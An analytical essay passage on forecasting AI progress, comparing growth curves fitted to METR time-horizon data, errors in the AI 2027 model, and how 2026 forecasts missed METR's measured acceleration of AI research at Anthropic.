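| AI 2027's superexponential branch, with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
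| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Some of these curves fit only if we ignore certain results, such as the earliest ones, and titotal endorses none of them. The mid-2026 dates have passed without a measured horizon near either target, which counts against the two fastest curves. The other four still give a very wide range of dates.

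By February 2026, more data had still not shown which growth curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four curves fitted to METR's revised task suite, all of which describe the past about equally well. Steady doubling reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, 10 months after the faster of the two accelerating curves, which reaches it in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, a gap of 31 months. The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either horizon.

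The same analysis included a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting it to the data barely moved that date from the prior assumption, so any forecast date for an infinite horizon must rest on something other than the measurements. One commenter said that METR's older results, which go back to 2019, would probably favour steady doubling or slight acceleration, but the four curves still fitted about equally well when those results were added.

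Waiting a year may not help much to tell the curves apart either. After 12.4 months, a superexponential curve that starts with a 3.6-month doubling has doubled four times, a 16-fold increase, compared with 11-fold for steady doubling every 3.6 months. The two predicted horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the usual error in a single estimate, put by METR at a factor of two in each direction. Results from several models would narrow that error only if their errors were mostly independent.

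### Why expect growth to accelerate?

The measurements don't show which growth curve is right, so the choice depends on arguments about how AI improves. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic noted that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019. They also thought people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

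titotal replied that the recent speed-up might be a single jump, or the start of a faster but steady trend. Longer tasks might also be especially hard for AI, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from than of week-long ones. The argument from human experience is also too vague to support a figure of 10%. With 20 working days in a month, the 10% rule implies that the step from one month to two takes 63% as long as the step from one day to two. Neither side measured anything that could confirm or refute this.

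Another of the original arguments was mistaken. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that growth was even more superexponential than it looked, because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was, because they bring release dates closer together than training dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

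Lifland has nevertheless become more confident in superexponential growth, giving it a probability of about 90% in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His main reason is that AI should eventually have an infinite time horizon. If an AI became better than the best people at tasks of every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%, so its horizon would have no upper limit. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to accelerate at some point.

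titotal finds infinite horizons unreasonable, because taken literally they would involve tasks that take a person forever. But an infinite horizon only requires that longer tasks don't defeat the AI. A computer adding up a column of numbers has an infinite horizon in this sense, since there is no length of column at which it starts to fail half the time.

But the argument doesn't show when acceleration would start. The horizon could double steadily for years and shoot up only when AI is close to outperforming people at everything. Lifland expects a more gradual change and gives a second argument for it. Very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, whereas short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. Going from 100-year to 500-year tasks should therefore take less new skill than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks.

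This is plausible but hard to quantify. Lifland calls the shape of the curve very hard to set, and says his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on past data. He chose $\alpha$ mainly by writing down how difficult various jumps seemed to him, before checking what value they implied. He does make one testable prediction, that as AI gets better at long tasks, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. In the interview, he said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

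His 90% also refers to growth relative to the inputs to AI development, mainly computing power and better algorithms, rather than growth over time. He expects those inputs to grow more slowly within a few years unless AI has automated much more work by then. Growth could therefore be superexponential in his sense and still look steady, or even slow down, when plotted against time.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that acceleration has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes on these tasks, so longer ones are not much harder for it. On many other tasks, AIs still show poor judgment and have trouble recognising their errors. If so, different kinds of work may need different growth curves, and a horizon averaged over all of them could follow none of those curves.

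### Coding mistakes and structural choices

The AI 2027 forecasters replied to the critique in late 2025. They accepted some of its points and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. But they rejected its advice against basing important decisions on models with so little evidence. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about how soon AI will change the value of the degree, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming the change is far off. They think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model lets other people find its flaws.

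This is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't justify giving one particular curve 40–45% of the weight. titotal recommended looking for plans that work under very different futures. The forecasters agreed, and also liked the demonstration that many curves fit the data, but they continued to dispute how likely superexponential growth is.

Fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The table separates the changes by type, using the results of the simpler method.

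| Change | Type | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the calculation of how much AI speeds up research | Coding mistake | 9 months later |
| Represent research effort and its diminishing returns more fully | Structural choice | 13 months later |
| Make superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | Structural choice | 5 months later |
| Allow for uncertainty in software's share of AI progress | Parameter | 3 months later |
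| Raise software's share from 50% to 55% | Parameter | 1 month earlier |
| Allow for uncertainty in the 10% figure | Parameter | 1 month later |

The effects don't add up exactly, partly because each comes from a limited number of random runs.

The coding mistake was in the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's values had research running at 1.1 times its normal speed in 2025 and at 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. He meant the program to use 1.87 halfway between the two, but it used 3.06. titotal found the mistake by running the calculation backwards, which implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. A separate coding mistake distorted the growth curve on AI 2027's public chart, but it didn't affect the forecast because the model had not produced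 that curve.

Once someone finds a coding mistake, both sides can agree on how to fix it, but no similar test can settle a structural choice. The change that mattered most, to how the model represents research effort, replaced one debatable assumption with others that seemed more realistic. The small effect of allowing for uncertainty in the 10% figure is easy to misread, because that test varied how sharply growth accelerates in the superexponential runs without removing acceleration from the model.

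### A bend in the measuring scale

Even if the measured horizon did start to accelerate, AI progress might not have accelerated. METR's method assumes that each doubling in task length makes tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 and used data from 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty rises with length. On tasks left out of the fitting, their model predicted success better on average than METR's straight line, by all 12 of the measures they used.

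Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so steadily rising ability would look like rapid progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, followed by a slowdown.

Even if ability keeps rising at today's rate, unusually easy or hard doublings between 40 and 640 hours would change a forecast.

| Difficulty of each doubling from 40 to 640 hours | Time to reach 640 hours | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
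|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 14.4 months | 20.3 months |
| Half as much | 7.2 months | 13.1 months |
| Twice as much | 28.8 months | 34.7 months |

In the second row, the horizon doubles every 1.8 months for a while. A forecaster might mistake this for superexponential growth and extend it, but the doubling time returns to 3.6 months once the horizon passes 640 hours. The dates in the table are still correct for someone who cares only about the horizon, but it would be a mistake to infer that AI research had sped up.

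Some evidence suggests that the scale is fairly even overall. *BRIDGE* (2026), which also used METR's data, reports that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation, though a line can fit that well and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each AI's ability without converting difficulty back into task length. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. If so, its steady growth is not an artifact of the flat stretch.

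The fitting method can also distort the trend. METR found that the mistaken penalty it removed in March 2026 had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Because the strong models are mostly recent, the penalty made growth look faster than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the scale will stay even for tasks longer than those METR has timed. It could turn flat again, or steep. Lifland's argument about general skills implies that it will turn flat, since he expects each doubling in task length to add less difficulty than the one before.

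## When AI forecasts missed in 2026, which kind of error was to blame?

Most of the AI forecasts that missed in 2026 predicted slower progress than occurred, mainly because forecasters underestimated how capable AI already was or how fast it was improving. The largest miss came in November, when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Either a wrong estimate of the present or a flaw in the forecasters' model could explain most of that miss, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

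### The 24-hour forecast

On January 14, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

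Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new measurement alone was weak evidence for such a large change. Growing from 5 hours to 24 in a year means doubling every 5.3 months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so at that rate its horizon should have been about 7 hours, which is within METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model was only slightly above the trend at 50% success and about on it at 80%. METR's Joel Becker said the staff were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

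Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally either. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months of progress still to come, it was hard to believe that AIs would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

By November, the best models could finish tasks about a work week long. If the year ends at 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Any one of these mistakes would fully explain the January miss:

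| Mistake | What it implies for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| The horizon started at 8.3 hours, not 5 | About 190 hours |
| It doubled every 4 months, not every 5.3 | 320 hours |
| Each doubling took 27% less time than the last | Infinite by August 2027 |

METR's wide range for Opus 4.5 easily includes 8.3 hours. But a four-month doubling time agrees with several other estimates of recent growth, so a wrong growth rate is the more likely explanation. No other evidence suggests acceleration as sharp as 27% per doubling.

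### Ten forecasts about specific tasks

Cotra had also made ten predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year, and scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas, she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one.

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
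| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a superior visual novel: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: mathematics done, writing doubtful |

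If the probabilities were right, we would expect AI to reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December. It had reached three or four by mid-August, with about 60% of the time gone, which is close to what we would expect from well-calibrated forecasts. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but ten forecasts are too few to distinguish that from luck.

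AI did much better than predicted in mathematics and a little better in games, but roughly as predicted in logistics and video. A single underestimate of AI's general level would have put it ahead of the predictions in every area. Cotra had also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters instead overestimated progress. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes.

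The AI 2027 scenario was also too fast at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% after more data arrived in July.

Across a wider group of forecasters, underestimates were far more common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons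 were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's researchers were still reporting the same pace in November.

If these errors were independent noise, about half of the forecasts would have been too fast. The lopsided result suggests a shared cause. Because forecasters mostly read the same evidence, that cause could be a single surprise, in which case hundreds of misses provide little more evidence than one.

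### The AI Futures Model before November

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new model in December 2025 and revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Until August, its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
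|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways to locate the milestone |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The November milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is harder to reach. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

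In December, readers asked whether another year of data would make the forecasts less uncertain. The AI Futures Project expected that it would, on average, and that signs of faster progress would probably make the forecasters slightly more confident.

The April change mostly corrected a parameter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. They cited METR's revised tasks, results from new models and a closer look at older data. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

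By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower target. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a steady rate, the shorter doubling time brings the date of a three-year horizon forward by about 19 months. Lowering the target to one year then brings the date forward by another six months. The real model includes acceleration, so Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half in total.

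In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the structure of the model. They no longer wanted to rely only on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or how sharply growth would accelerate. Their preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

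$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The forecast date for an Automated Coder depends heavily on which uplift figures we use. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess would therefore have to double 4.2 times, from 1 to 19. But Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken literally, those reports mean the excess doubled every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one model that was unusually far above the trend.

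| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Uplift of 2 in August, doubling every 5 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 2 in August, doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 in April, doubling every 3.5 months | Early 2027 |

Kokotajlo chose lower numbers because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date, and the group said it felt somewhat more confident. But the three methods were not independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

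### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

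METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. That is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

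The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate, which varies with the analysis. The next table applies the same 80% share to other estimates.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Relative to the earlier rate | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

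Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That forecast would have been about right if the estimate from all developers were correct. METR says the lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier results being understated, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The chart of Anthropic's scores is also consistent with different trends. dprkay's *Shortform* (2026) modifies the chart to show a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and this trend fits the scores quite well. METR argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with milder acceleration is harder to rule out.

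METR had other evidence, but most of it is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Measurement error could therefore explain part of the miss, but METR's wider evidence makes it unlikely to explain all of it.

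### Keeping the model and discarding runs

The AI Futures Model simulates many futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In November, Lifland and colleagues left the model's equations and input ranges unchanged but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 that month. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would reach that level.

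In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This moved the date later because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

This filtering corrects the starting state and the parameters together. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) already matched that of a median human researcher in September. Filtering can't correct the equations, because every surviving run uses the same ones. Some runs may match November because errors in their starting state or parameters offset faults in the equations, as GraphCast's adjusted starting states partly made up for faults in GraphCast.

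Repairing the structure means changing how the model represents AI research. Lifland and colleagues considered such changes as well as different parameters, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. They also made several simpler forecasts that don't use the full model:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
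| How much AI helps with each added point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These dates agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on recent data from one company. None of the methods that agreed in August predicted what happened in November.

### The case that forecasters misjudged the present

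Outsiders could not see the most advanced models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. The acceleration became clear once METR added internal models to the chart.

Anthropic also told the public less than it told METR. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

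The changing assessments of AI 2027 support the same conclusion. In August, the project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with coding uplift much further behind than the other measures. In November, it put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Coding uplift and overall speed-up are different but closely related measures. It seems more likely that the August estimate was too low than that AI went from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it in three months.

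A simplified calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the estimate of the present matters. Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power and partly because they find better methods. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. Suppose AI makes researchers do everything $L$ times as fast, while the growth of computing power stays the same. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumes that the rate of finding better methods rises only with the square root of $L$. The overall pace, relative to normal, is then

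$$(1-s) + s\sqrt{L}$$

| Source of the estimate | $L$ | Pace if $s$ is one half | Pace if $s$ is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's private estimate, which Kokotajlo considered in August | 1.7 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic's April survey, if its figure for coding applied to all research | 4 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff in November | 12 | 2.23 | 2.64 |

The same equation gives a modest or very large speed-up, depending on how much AI already helps researchers. A pace of 1.7 requires an $L$ between about 4 and 6. Cotra thinks the true figure must be higher, perhaps 10 for a doubling of the pace, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Either way, someone with the right estimate of $L$ could have used the equation unchanged to predict roughly what METR found.

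Some clues were public before the August forecast. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many people revising their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

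Distrusting the employees' figures now seems to have made the forecasts too slow, but forecasters had good reasons to be cautious. METR's study from early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) tried to update that result in February, it thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it called its data very weak evidence of how much, because of who had chosen to take part. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

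### The case that the model was wrong

An error in the present doesn't explain why capability and uplift moved together as they did. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides AI's contribution to its own progress into three links:

- **Capability to labour.** Better AI does more of the research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than expected, because research labour seems to have grown enormously while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress.
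- **Labour to total research effort.** Extra labour may achieve little if researchers lack computing power for experiments. This link seems slightly stronger than expected, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute.
- **Research effort to capability.** The same effort may have produced more progress than before. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025, so Davidson considers this link a bit stronger too.

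If a model underestimates the link between AI capabilities and uplift by a constant factor, it has a parameter error, but if the link keeps strengthening as AI improves, the model may need a different equation. Lifland and colleagues infer that each added point on the capabilities index has recently multiplied uplift by a larger factor than the point before. If so, a model that uses the same factor for every point would increasingly underestimate uplift as AI improved, even if its starting estimate were correct.

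The uplift model was also built around coding. In August, Halstead noted that the group was not using AI's research taste to predict the Automated Coder, although early results suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 already matched human experts on some research tasks. If much of the speed-up came from better choices of experiment, even an accurate estimate of coding uplift would have missed that part. Davidson leaves open whether coding, other research skills or something else caused the speed-up.

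This case is plausible, but it depends heavily on employees' reports of uplift. If employees exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, the apparent strengthening could be a fault in the survey. The case that forecasters misjudged the present needs fewer new assumptions and has more direct evidence, including Anthropic's private August figures, but there could also have been a structural error.

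### What data would separate the explanations?

The most direct test would be to rerun the August model, unchanged, with an accurate description of Anthropic in August. That would require dated scores for internal models, records of the computing power used for experiments, and a trustworthy measure of how much AI was helping researchers. If the model then gave a good chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, the main error was in the starting state. If it still gave less than 4%, forecasters would have to look for the error in the parameters or the equations.

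A controlled trial could supply the missing measure of uplift. A company could randomly assign research tasks to its newest AI or an older one, with staff using whichever was assigned, then compare the results. To avoid the problem METR had in February, the company would have to include staff regardless of how useful they expected AI to be. Varying the amount of computing power available for experiments would also show how soon computing power becomes a bottleneck, which Davidson considers an open question.

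Outsiders without access to such data can check how forecasts miss after they are corrected. If only the starting point was wrong, correcting it should leave some later forecasts too fast and others too slow. If the forecasts soon become too slow again, the growth rate also needs correcting. If they keep missing in the same direction after both corrections, that would suggest the equation has the wrong form.

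The filtered model's median of February 2027 will be a weak early check, because half of its runs reach the milestone later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures forecasters all consider it likely. Remeasuring Anthropic's pace every few months would provide more information than waiting for the milestone. The measurements would also remain useful if governments or companies deliberately slowed AI down, which the project's forecasts assume won't happen.
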